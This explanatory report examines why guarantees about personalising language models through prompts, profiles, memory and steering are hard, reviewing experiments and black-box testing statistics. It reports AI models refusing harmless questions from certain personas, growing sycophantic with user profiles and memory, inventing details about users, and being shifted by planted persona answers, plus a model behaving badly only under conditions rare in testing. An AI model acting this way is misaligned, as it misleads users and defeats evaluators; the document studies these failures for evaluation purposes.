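# Why it is hard to guarantee how a large language model will adapt to its user or setting

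## What does it mean to adapt a language model at inference time, and what would a guarantee say?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a half-written letter. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. One model typically serves everybody, so a twelve-year-old with physics homework and a physics professor may send questions to the same program. Developers who want the two to receive different answers usually add text before the question, such as "the user is twelve years old", or adjust the program's calculations while it runs, rather than train a second model.

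The extra text is part of the *context*, which here means everything the model receives besides the user's current question, including instructions, a profile, memories of earlier conversations, examples and retrieved documents. *Contextualisation* means adapting a model's behaviour to a setting, culture, task or person at *inference time*, when someone runs the trained model to get an answer. The model itself does not change. Adapting to one individual is called *personalisation*.

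*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes people's hopes and fears about personalisation. A tutor could adapt to what its pupil has already learned, a medical assistant to the patient's history, and a legal assistant to the jurisdiction. The same assistants could also build intimate profiles of their users, repeat users' existing opinions back to them, or become hard to do without. These benefits and risks are hard to separate, because an assistant useful enough to depend on invites over-dependence, and a more empathetic one draws out more private information.

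A guarantee is appealing because it would establish in advance what the adapted model will and won't do. To state one, we need some idea of what the program computes.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a next-token score (or logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred such choices, each conditional on all the earlier ones. Because of the random draws, the same question with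 the same context can produce different answers.

A language model computes with two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. The *weights* are the strengths of the connections between the model's simple processing units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts these connections a little whenever the model makes a mistake. Large models have billions of weights, which stay fixed at inference time. The *activations* are the intermediate results between the input and the scores, which the model computes afresh for each text, layer after layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, a component named attention lets the calculation at one token draw on the tokens before it, some more heavily than others. This is how "twelve" in a profile can affect the choice of a word forty tokens into the answer.

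A language model has no separate setting for the user's age. It receives the context and the question as one sequence of tokens, with marker tokens in between. Kirk and colleagues express personalisation as making the next-token probability depend on the user as well as on the preceding words. This is a fair description of the aim, but in an actual model the user is present only as more text or as an outside change to the numbers the model computes. How an age such as "twelve" affects the answer depends on weights that nobody set by hand.

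### The ways to adapt it, and the access each one needs

Most contextualisation is done by adding text to the model's context. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. A user profile works in the same way, but contains facts about the person instead of rules for the product. Memory carries such facts from one conversation to another. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) opens with the example of a user who tells an assistant on Monday that they can't stand jazz, so the assistant should not suggest a jazz playlist on Friday. Usually software stores the remark and pastes it back into the context when it looks relevant. Retrieval does the same with documents, such as a school's syllabus. A few worked examples in the context can also lead the model to do a new task, or to do an old one differently, which researchers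 call *in-context learning*. There are competing theories about why this works.

Anyone who can send text to a model and read the reply can use all of these methods. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their next level, grey-box access, adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities from which the software draws each token. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights and activations and the freedom to retrain it.

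Some methods require more access to a model than sending it queries. A developer who can see the next-token scores and control which token comes next can alter the scores before a token is drawn. *Activation steering* adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations partway through the calculation. In one common method, which *SteerX* (2025) illustrates, the developer subtracts the activations for neutral responses from those for the user's own responses to the same requests, then averages the differences to get a "style vector" for that user. *FleetPilot* (2026) varies this method by keeping an old question and answer fixed, changing only the context around them, and choosing among the resulting vectors based on the current question. Both require reading and changing the activations, so they suit models with public weights or providers working on their own models. Steering would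 also be possible under an arrangement Casper and colleagues describe, in which outsiders can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy it.

### Context Steering, worked through

The score-changing method with the simplest mathematics comes from He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, which appeared the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The software runs the model twice at every step, once with the context and once without it. The difference between the two scores for a token measures how much the context favours that token. The method then multiplies this difference by a number λ (lambda), which the developer chooses, and adds it on:

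new score = score with context + λ × (score with context − score without context)

or, with the terms collected,

new score = (1 + λ) × score with context − λ × score without context.

At λ = 0 this is the ordinary prompt. At λ = −1 the context drops out altogether. Positive values exaggerate its effect.

Suppose the tutor's answer so far is "A force is a", the context is "I am twelve years old", and only three tokens could come next. The scores in this table are invented, and the percentages are calculated from them with the formula and rounded.

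| Next token | Score without context | Score with context | Difference | Probability at λ = −1 | at λ = 0 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 19% | 45% | 74% | 96% |
| vector | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 51% | 27% | 10% | 1% |
| quantity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 31% | 27% | 16% | 3% |

With λ = 1, the new score for "push" is 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0, for "vector" 2 × 1.5 − 2.0 = 1.0, and for "quantity" 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5. Raising e to these powers gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 4.5, which add up to 27.3, so the probability of "push" is 20.1/27.3, or about 74%. The probability of "quantity" falls even though the context did not change its score, because probabilities must sum to one. The software draws a token, appends it to both versions of the text, and repeats the procedure.

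Each token's new probability is proportional to p₀ × (p₁/p₀)^(1 + λ), where p₀ is its probability without the context and p₁ is its probability with it. The restatement by He and colleagues prints the exponent as λ, which must be a slip, since λ = 0 would then remove the context's effect instead of leaving it unchanged.

He and colleagues tested the method on a small open model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using requests such as "I like comedy movies, tell me about the movie Blade Runner 2049". Fifteen participants each rated 70 responses for personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing λ. Ratings rose with λ (a rank correlation of 0.67). On a set of school science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. The method roughly doubles the computation, and it tends to become numerically unstable from about λ = 4. They also leave open how to steer by several pieces of context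 at once and whether the effect survives in long inputs, which are large gaps for a product with a real user profile.

We can prove that at λ = −1 the text marked as context has no influence on the answer, for any context and any question, because it drops out of the formula. (Personal details in the question itself can still affect the answer.) For any other λ, the formula determines how far the new scores move from the model's own two sets of scores, but it doesn't guarantee that those scores contain anything sensible about twelve-year-olds. With the context "I am a toddler", the model at λ = 3 explains Newton's second law with a "WOWZA!" and a lot of giggling. If the model learned in training to associate a group of people with a silly or insulting way of speaking, a larger λ will generally produce more of it.

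### Two senses of "black box"

People often say that nobody can promise more because the model is a black box. The phrase has two meanings, which call for different remedies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary. For language models, we will call the proprietary case *closed access*, meaning that outsiders see only inputs and outputs. We will call the other case an *opaque mechanism*, meaning that nobody can explain how the weights produce the behaviour, even though the weights may be available to read.

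A model can be secret without being too complicated to understand. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is closed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which restates Rudin's distinction, notes that COMPAS's documentation suggests a mechanism people could follow if they were allowed to see it. An open-weight language model has the opposite problem. Anyone can download it and inspect every weight and activation, but still be unable to explain why it dropped the word "vector" for a twelve-year-old.

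Developers design the training process, but "in almost all cases" they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computation its weights and activations carry out. In one of its better-known successes, researchers studied a small transformer they had trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Even for this toy network with a single, perfectly defined task, the researchers worked out the method only in retrospect. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found the field still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

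Someone who has a model's weights can compute the exact probability of every possible next token for any single context and question. But no one can check a guarantee about all contexts by running the model on each one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different contexts of just a hundred tokens. Casper and colleagues make this point about auditors who see only outputs, but it applies equally to someone who owns the weights and can only use them to run the model. Both lack an accurate description of the mechanism that is much shorter than the list of its results.

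A guarantee may not always need an explanation of how the model works. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses a view on which people can establish that a system is reliable without understanding its inner workings. Statistical guarantees take this approach, relying instead on a record of the model's behaviour. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants models simple enough to read, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 inputs. However, her best evidence concerns tables of meaningful data, and nobody has a model that simple that can hold a conversation about physics.

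### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts, and leaving one out usually makes the guarantee sound better than it is. The first is a *specification*, a statement of intended behaviour precise enough to check an answer against. The second is a range of contexts, which may be a set (every context of a certain kind) or a distribution (contexts weighted by how often they occur among real users). The third is a failure probability, the share of cases in which the guarantee may fail. The fourth is the assumptions the guarantee depends on.

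Suppose the tutor's context includes the sentence "The user is twelve years old". We can use a checkable specification in which an answer passes if it uses only words from a published list for that age. If we allow a 5% probability of failure, we could make three quite different guarantees.

- The *worst-case guarantee* holds for every possible context and question. For every context that contains the sentence about age, whatever else it contains, and for every question: the answer passes. A softer version lets the random draw of tokens fail 5% of the time, but it still makes no exception for any context or question.
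- The *per-context guarantee* holds, with a stated probability, for each given user or context. For each context c: Pr(answer passes, given context c) ≥ 95%. Here the question varies, as this particular child's questions do, and so do the draws. The child does not. Statisticians call such a guarantee conditional.
- The *average guarantee* holds with a stated probability over the whole population of users and questions: Pr(answer passes) ≥ 95%, where the context is itself a random draw from all the tutor's users. The statisticians' word is marginal.

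Suppose a tutor must keep its answers to a word list for each pupil's age, and a thousand pupils, forty of them aged twelve, ask equally many questions. If the tutor fails the twelve-year-olds every time and never fails anyone else, 96% of its answers pass, so a guarantee about the average can hold without protecting those forty at all. Now suppose that a child's ordinary questions nearly always get a suitable answer, but "pretend I'm a professor" never does. As long as the child seldom types it, the per-context guarantee holds, but the worst-case one is false. For the same specification and failure probability, a worst-case guarantee implies the per-context one for the contexts it covers, and a per-context guarantee that covers everybody implies the average one, but neither implication holds in reverse.

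A worst-case guarantee requires the most knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or serves some other practical goal. A worst-case guarantee about an unaided model would require something close to prediction on arbitrary inputs.

A guarantee also depends on assumptions. The tutor's guarantee may assume that the stated age is true, that the provider has not switched to a newer model since the tests, that the memory software pasted the profile into the context, and that next term's questions resemble last term's. A worst-case guarantee can do without the last assumption, which is much of its appeal. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies at all. For example, a nine-year-old using her brother's account may still get good answers from the tutor,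 but the guarantee doesn't cover them because the stated age is wrong.

The form of guarantee to ask for depends on what is at stake. The "bounds" that Kirk and colleagues propose help somewhat with this choice, although they are legal and normative limits rather than statistical ones. They have three tiers. The law sets the highest, which covers things no user should be able to personalise a model towards, such as incitement to genocide or child abuse material. Within the law, each provider sets further limits, for example on extreme political positions. Users can adjust whatever remains, including style, reading level and what the system remembers. A lower tier may never override a higher one. A guarantee for the legal tier would have to be worst-case, because it must hold whatever a user puts in the context, including text written to break it. For reading level, a per-context guarantee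 would be enough, and many people would accept an average one.

### Nobody has specified "suits this user"

The word list was a convenient substitute for what a parent wants from the tutor, which is an answer that suits this child. An answer can stay on the list and be wrong about physics, or fail the test by introducing "vector" and still be what a curious twelve-year-old needed. Suitability has no agreed specification. One could measure it with a readability formula, a teacher's rating, the child's own rating, or the child's marks a month later. All of these can be checked, but they will disagree. The parent, teacher and child may also want different things.

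Kirk and colleagues do not claim that a personalised model produces outcomes its user would endorse on reflection. The movie experiment gives some support for this caution. With the plain prompt, the model's summary of Blade Runner 2049 warned that a lover of comedies might not find it a "laugh-out-loud comedy". At λ = 3, the summary instead emphasised the film's supposed moments of levity, such as humorous exchanges between the androids. When asked how personalised the responses were, participants gave higher ratings at high λ, but the warning would probably have been more useful to someone choosing a film.

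Researchers often use another language model as the judge, since people are slow and expensive. He et al. had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and relevance to the user's preferences, and report that its verdicts correlated with human judgements "up to 68%", or up to 77% with ties broken. If those are rates of agreement, as they appear to be, GPT-4 and the humans disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons even at best. Even a sound guarantee would inherit this disagreement if its specification were GPT-4's verdict.

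## How reliably does context change behaviour as intended?

Researchers usually test the effect of context by asking a model the same question with and without it, then comparing the answers. A relevant document should often change the answer, but an irrelevant sentence should not. The effect of a user profile is harder to judge because it should change the advice or the wording but not the facts. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models often responded as intended, but failure rates differed enormously between models. Most of those models now have successors, so the exact figures go out of date quickly.

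### Irrelevant context changes the answer

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested how five small open models choose between "he" and "she" in 360 sentences. In one, a mechanic phones a customer to say that he or she has finished the repair. Nothing in the sentence reveals the mechanic's gender, so a model that must choose a pronoun can only guess. The researchers gave the models each sentence first alone and then after another sentence about the same two people. In the mechanic example, the added sentence contained a pronoun for the customer but no clue to the mechanic's gender.

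When an added sentence mentioned a customer and "her car", all five models became more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic. In most of them, the customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than anything else the researchers measured, even though it was irrelevant. Stereotypes about who does which job predicted four models' choices when the sentence about the mechanic stood alone, but mostly stopped predicting them once the other sentence was added. A bias test built from isolated sentences may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves in the middle of a conversation.

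If the pronoun shifted every answer in the same predictable way, developers could correct for it in software. Kumar and colleagues checked this with a method called Contextuality-by-Default, which roughly tests whether each choice has its own probabilities that the added pronoun merely shifts. Depending on the model, between 19% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 52% (Phi-4) of 180 sentence pairs failed. No general correction would work for those pairs, and the researchers suggest that each context would need its own evaluation.

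I would not read too much into the exact percentages.

GPT-OSS 20B failed on more than a quarter of the pairs when the prompt listed "he" before "she", but on only 3% in the opposite order. The task also forces a choice between two answers when neither is right, so models might be more consistent on questions with a definite answer. Nobody has run the same test on people, who may well echo pronouns too. The five models have roughly 7 to 20 billion weights each, date from 2024 and 2025, and were never among the strongest.

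Adding a line about who is asking can change whether a model answers a factual question correctly. *Who's Asking?* (2025) describes a model that answered a question about Parkinson's disease correctly, then refused the same question from a retiree, apparently because it treated the question as a request for medical advice. A self-described "skilled safecracker" was likely to get refusals even on unrelated subjects. The researchers counted only 65 such refusals of harmless questions among 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated persona changed whether the answer was correct.

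Long stretches of irrelevant text can even stop a model from answering coherently. Llama 4 Scout nominally accepts ten million tokens. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) filled its context with unrelated conversations, typically tens of thousands of tokens long, before asking it for personal advice. The model produced gibberish, or replies such as "You are Llama 4", with 55% of these contexts and with 38% of real users' chat histories. The researchers excluded the contexts that caused this from their results for that model. They don't report the problem for the other four models they tested.

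### Relevant context goes unused

A model that ignored its context would pass every test with irrelevant sentences, but nobody could adapt it to anything. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use relevant context as well as whether they ignore irrelevant context. Models were given short passages that supported the answer they would have given anyway, contradicted it, or had nothing to do with the question. A model scored a point for giving the answer in a relevant passage. If the passage was irrelevant, it scored a point for giving the same answer as it had without one.

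They then tried seven techniques for improving these scores on up to nine models, from the old GPT-2 XL to Command A, which has 111 billion weights. Some techniques changed only the prompt, one retrained the model, and others switched off parts of its attention component. Two were related to Context Steering, which compares the model's predictions with and without the context.

No technique handled both relevant and irrelevant passages well. Switching off the parts of the model that favour its own memory made it follow contradicting passages more often, but also made it worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. One technique related to Context Steering had the opposite effect. On the two realistic datasets, which use Wikipedia passages and evidence from the web, the average gain across all passages was close to zero. Better prompts did relatively little harm anywhere. A developer who knows that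 a search system returns many irrelevant passages can choose a technique that handles them well, but most developers won't know in advance what each user's search will return.

The third dataset, CounterFact, consists of simple artificial sentences that contradict well-known facts. Three of the techniques brought every model to a perfect score on its contradicting passages, but they did not come close to this on the realistic datasets. Someone who tested only on CounterFact could have reported a 100% success rate and badly overestimated how well the method would work in a product.

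All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The larger ones generally used context better on the realistic data, which is a reason to expect improvement since then. No passage was longer than a paragraph. The scoring also gave models credit for following a passage that was wrong: when the researchers replaced the correct answer in a Wikipedia passage with a false one, a model earned its point by repeating the false answer. That rule is right for a passage from a school's current syllabus, but not for one from a mistaken web page.

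Real profiles and chat histories can be much longer than a paragraph. In *Long Context, Less Focus*, Gu (2026) used a language model to expand about 2,000 invented personas into contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. Each test gave a model one of these contexts and a vague request, such as one for hardware recommendations. The model had to pick the best of five responses, so guessing would score 20%. The other four each had a deliberate flaw, such as leaving out one of the user's requirements or inventing a detail.

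| Model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 77% | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 64% | 57% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 65% | 59% | 57% | 49% |
| Mistral 123B | 52% | 50% | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 29% | 26% | 28% | 8% |

Every model in the table did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 1,000. Gu describes the decline as monotonic, meaning that it never reverses, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained seven points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. That gain could be chance, because with only 156 test cases at each length from 64,000 tokens up, a score of about 60% has a margin of error of around eight points either way. Gemini's loss of 21 points is much less likely to be chance. Llama's score of 8% is far below what guessing would produce, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

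Even with a short context, the best model got about one case in five wrong. Some of those errors may matter little to a user, because a wrong option could differ from the right one by a single dropped requirement. Choosing a response is also a different task from writing one. The three strongest models date from late 2025, and two of them are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, so the scores probably understate what the best models could do even then.

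Gu also hid phone numbers, addresses and other personal details in the contexts and asked models to count or classify them. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 63% to 54% as the contexts grew from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The benchmark presents this as a measure of privacy, but accuracy at counting or classifying personal details doesn't measure whether a model will disclose them.

### The missing fact may be the one that matters

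Even when a user's profile is accurate and the model uses all of it, the profile may lack the fact that should have decided the answer. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether to take a job offer. The assistant doesn't know that the user's partner has just lost a job or that their child is dreading a new school, and it may not ask.

To test how personal context changes models' advice, researchers invented ten people and thirty requests for advice, and listed the personal facts that could change the answer to each request. For example, a heart condition could change the advice for someone who wants to train for a marathon. Five models answered the requests with and without a short profile of the person, and GPT-5.2 graded the responses.

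With no user profile, the five models invented information in at most 1% of their answers. With a profile, the rate rose to between 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.7% for Qwen3-235B, and all five models mentioned fewer of the relevant things they didn't know. Part of the rise may be unsurprising, since a model that knows nothing about a user has fewer details to embellish. But providing more of the profile didn't eliminate the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 still invented information in 3.3% to 5.3% of its answers when given anything from a quarter of a profile to all of it.

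The proposed remedy is a list of six headings, such as health, deadlines and the user's other roles, with "unknown" written wherever the profile has no information. One invented user, a 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer, asks for a letter telling his doctor that he will stop getting recommended vaccines. Given an ordinary profile, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer but still drafted the letter. With the headings added, it held off on drafting the letter and asked about his oncologist. Across the five models, the headings reduced how often models with a profile invented details to between 1.7% and 4.0%. Usefulness ratings fell by about 0.2 on a five-point scale because the models asked more questions before answering. In a further test on Claude Sonnet 4, that loss disappeared once the questions were answered.

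In the same experiment, ordinary profiles raised usefulness ratings and reduced harmful advice for all five models. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, harmful advice fell from 19% to 13% of answers. The profiles therefore helped on balance, at least for these invented people. Four of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the fifth, Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026.

### Profiles and memories can make a model too agreeable

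*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't, is the best-measured side effect of personalisation. Jain and colleagues studied it with real users. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person telling each story to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

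Each model answered with no context, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that history. The changes are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
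| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a user profile summarising the conversations did far more damage than the full conversations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. If so, the models were following the developer's prompt, which was too broad. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority verdict of three people in 81.5% of a sample of 300.

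*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, across three memory systems and five models. It traced a substantial part of the increase to the step that extracts memories from the conversation. One plausible reason is that the extracted summary keeps a user's opinion but loses the doubts and circumstances around it.

Memory also makes this kind of sycophancy hard for the user to notice. Suppose a pupil once told the tutor that heavy objects always fall faster, and the software stored the remark. Weeks later the pupil asks a neutral question about falling objects, and the software adds the old remark to the context. *PersistBench* (2026) includes tests like this, which pair an objective question with stored memories that express a plainly false or extreme view. Some of the memories also claim that the user is an expert. *MemSyco-Bench*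 (2026) argues that assistants should be tested on whether they can decide when a retrieved memory should guide their answer and when to set it aside.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta report the broadest measurement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users make doubtful claims about facts, morals, themselves or their work, and measured how often models agreed when they should have corrected or questioned the claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the same user directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points on average across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so having a profile alone doesn't explain the effect. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced the rate.

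When 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points. Distance seems to weaken the unwanted effects of a profile as well as the useful ones. Keeping a profile influential over a long conversation might therefore increase sycophancy as well as improve personalisation.

An automated grader judged these answers too, and it agreed with human experts on about 92% of two test samples. Its 8% error rate is larger than the 7-point effect, but the grader judged the same messages with and without a profile, so its mistakes could produce the difference only if they favoured one condition. A larger limitation is that the researchers designed every message to tempt the model into agreement. They present the result as a stress test, and it is weak evidence of how often real users get such answers.

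In *The Severance Problem*, by contrast, profiles made sycophancy less common in all five models, reducing it from between 7% and 20% of answers to between 1% and 7%. The two experiments use different definitions of sycophancy. Litvak and Liu count an answer as sycophantic if it supports the user's plan without raising a critical missing fact, and their profiles often contain a fact that counts against the plan, such as a history of cancer. The Meta profiles describe who the user is, which usually has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A profile can give a model grounds to disagree with the user, but it can also encourage the model to please them. Which effect is stronger will depend on what the profile contains.

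It isn't always clear that the effect is a fault. Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain government policies and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own politics. When a model could guess students' views from the chat history, they rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to those views on a four-point scale. The researchers call this "perspective sycophancy", but a user who had asked for explanations suited to their outlook might call it a success.

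### A persona can carry over from earlier text

Most of these side effects come from text about the user, but earlier answers in the conversation can also affect how a model behaves. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, placed harmless, nonsensical questions in the context, each with one of two answers. The researchers changed only the answers to match different personas. The models picked up the persona from these answers and acted on it when later asked questions about safety.

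None of the planted questions was about safety, so a person or program searching the context for dangerous material would find nothing to remove. This may not matter much for a guarantee about average behaviour, because few ordinary conversations contain such a pattern, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

### Newer models do better, but a success rate is not a guarantee

Models differ so much that general statements about "language models" can mislead. In the Meta experiment, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, which came out in early 2026. GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase with real users' profiles, while GPT 4.1 Mini, from the same company and about seven months older, showed a 16-point increase. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right personalised response in 79% of short contexts, against 29% for Llama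 3.3 70B. Some of these gaps reflect size as well as age, but none of these failures should be treated as a fixed property of the technology. By October 2026, even the best models in these comparisons had successors, which may do better.

Users need more than stability, however. GPT 5.1 hardly changed when given a profile, but even without one it failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 41% of its answers. All 14 models in the Meta experiment also shifted in the same direction, though Claude 4.6 Opus shifted only very slightly.

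Even if a future model passed 99% of such tests, the result would describe its behaviour only with the messages, profiles and grader that the researchers used. The perfect scores on CounterFact show how little a result can carry over to another set of questions.

The failure rate also varies with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied how open their invented users seemed to disagreement. Without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with the most open users 14% of the time and with the least open 34%.

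Even rare failures also add up when people ask many questions. The students in the two-week study asked an average of 90 questions each, or about 3,400 in total. If an assistant had answered suitably 99% of the time, the students would still have received about 34 unsuitable answers.

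## What can testing from the outside establish?

A tester who can only send questions to a model and read its replies can prove some things about it. How much they can prove depends on the number of tests, the number of different users the guarantee must cover, and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Take the tutor that must keep its answers to a word list, and let p be its failure rate, the share of answers that break the rule. A tester draws n questions at random from those that pupils really ask, each with the profile of the pupil who asked it, and every answer passes. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

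(1 − p)^n.

An AI tutor that fails 1% of the time will still pass 100 trials in a row 37% of the time, so 100 trials without a failure are weak evidence. It will pass 299 in a row just under 5% of the time. A tester who requires 299 trials without a failure therefore has at most a 5% chance of approving a tutor whose failure rate is 1% or higher. That limit on the procedure's error rate is what "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%" means. The probability that a particular tutor is good enough also depends on how common bad tutors are.

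Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the highest failure rate compatible with n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on whether the absence of failures means that everything is all right.

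The rule applies only when no trial fails. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every bad answer. If the grader misses a quarter of them, 299 trials with no recorded failures support a limit of about 1.3% instead of 1%.

### A million profiles

Those 299 trials support only an average guarantee. For a per-context guarantee, the tester has to repeat them with each profile in turn.

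Suppose a profile consists of twenty yes/no fields, such as whether the pupil has dyslexia or speaks English at home, which allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 different profiles. At 299 trials each, the tester needs about 314 million queries, which would take almost a year at ten answers a second. A large company could afford this, but each extra field doubles the number of queries, so forty fields would take about a million years at the same speed. Real profiles are also usually free text, with no fixed number of fields.

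Even with 313 million queries, a tutor that failed exactly 1% of the time with every profile would pass the 299-trial test for about 52,000 profiles by luck. To keep the chance of even one such false pass below 5%, the tester would need 1,678 trials per profile without a failure. Even a good tutor that failed only 0.1% of the time would not pass the test for about a quarter of the profiles, because it would fail at least one of the 299 trials.

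A compromise that requires fewer trials is to draw 299 pupils at random and run 299 trials with each one's profile. If none of the trials produces a failure, the tester can put an upper bound on the share of pupils with an unacceptable profile, but won't know which pupils they are.

| Claim supported by clean tests, at 95% confidence | Queries |
|---|---|
| The failure rate across all pupils and questions is below 1% | 299 |
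| At most about 1.05% of pupils have a profile with a failure rate of 1% or more | 89,401 |
| The failure rate is below 1% for each profile, with a separate 5% risk of error for each | 313,524,224 |
| The failure rate is below 1% for all profiles at once | 1,759,510,528 |

The tester can avoid most of this work by assuming that evidence about one profile applies to others. If only three of the twenty fields affect the failure rate, testing the eight resulting groups of pupils takes 2,392 queries. A weaker assumption is that changing one field moves the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A limit of 1% for one profile would then imply a limit of 3% for all of them, because two profiles can differ in at most twenty fields. More refined statistics, such as calibrated prediction sets, also need such an assumption to cover individual profiles.

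With closed access, a tester can refute such an assumption by finding two profiles with clearly different failure rates, but cannot confirm it. The 2,392 queries cover at most 0.23% of the profiles. A second tutor could give the same replies to all of them yet fail every question from one untested profile, and no analysis of the replies could tell the two tutors apart. The pronoun experiments by Kumar and colleagues are a reason to take this possibility seriously, since no general correction for context would have worked for many of their sentence pairs. A reason to believe that evidence carries over to untested profiles has to come from elsewhere, such as an understanding of how the model uses its profile.

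### When the tests don't resemble real use

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be when the tests are not a random sample of real use. It considers a model whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car that developers test mostly on clear roads and that someone then drives only in a snowy region.

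For the tutor, the condition might be that the context includes months of earlier conversations. Testers tend to start fresh conversations, so suppose the condition holds in a test with probability e = 0.0001. By spring, half of the pupils' questions come with a long history, so the condition holds in real use with probability d = 0.5. Each answer has a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and L is the average loss when the condition holds minus the average loss when it doesn't. If the tutor fails completely whenever there is a long history and answers well the rest of the time, L = 1 and the average loss in real use is 0.5.

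The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard technique, to compare a good tutor with a bad one that behaves identically unless the hidden condition holds.

1. Each random test misses the condition with probability 1 − e, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − e)^m.
2. When they all miss it, both tutors give the same replies, and the tester has to report the same estimate for both.
3. In real use the average losses of the two tutors differ by dL, so any single estimate is wrong by at least dL/2 for one of them.

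Srivastava concludes that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two tutors is at least

(dL/4) × (1 − e)^m.

With 1,000 tests, (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 is about 0.905, so the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. A tighter version of the same argument replaces the 4 with a 2, which raises the bound to about 0.23.

A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 trials would apply the rule of three and report a failure rate of at most 0.3%. This bound is correct for the test questions, since the bad tutor fails only 0.01% of them, but it fails half the questions that pupils ask. The tester would need about 30,000 random test questions (ln 20 divided by 0.0001) to have a 95% chance of meeting the hidden condition even once. Five random questions from real use would give a 97% chance.

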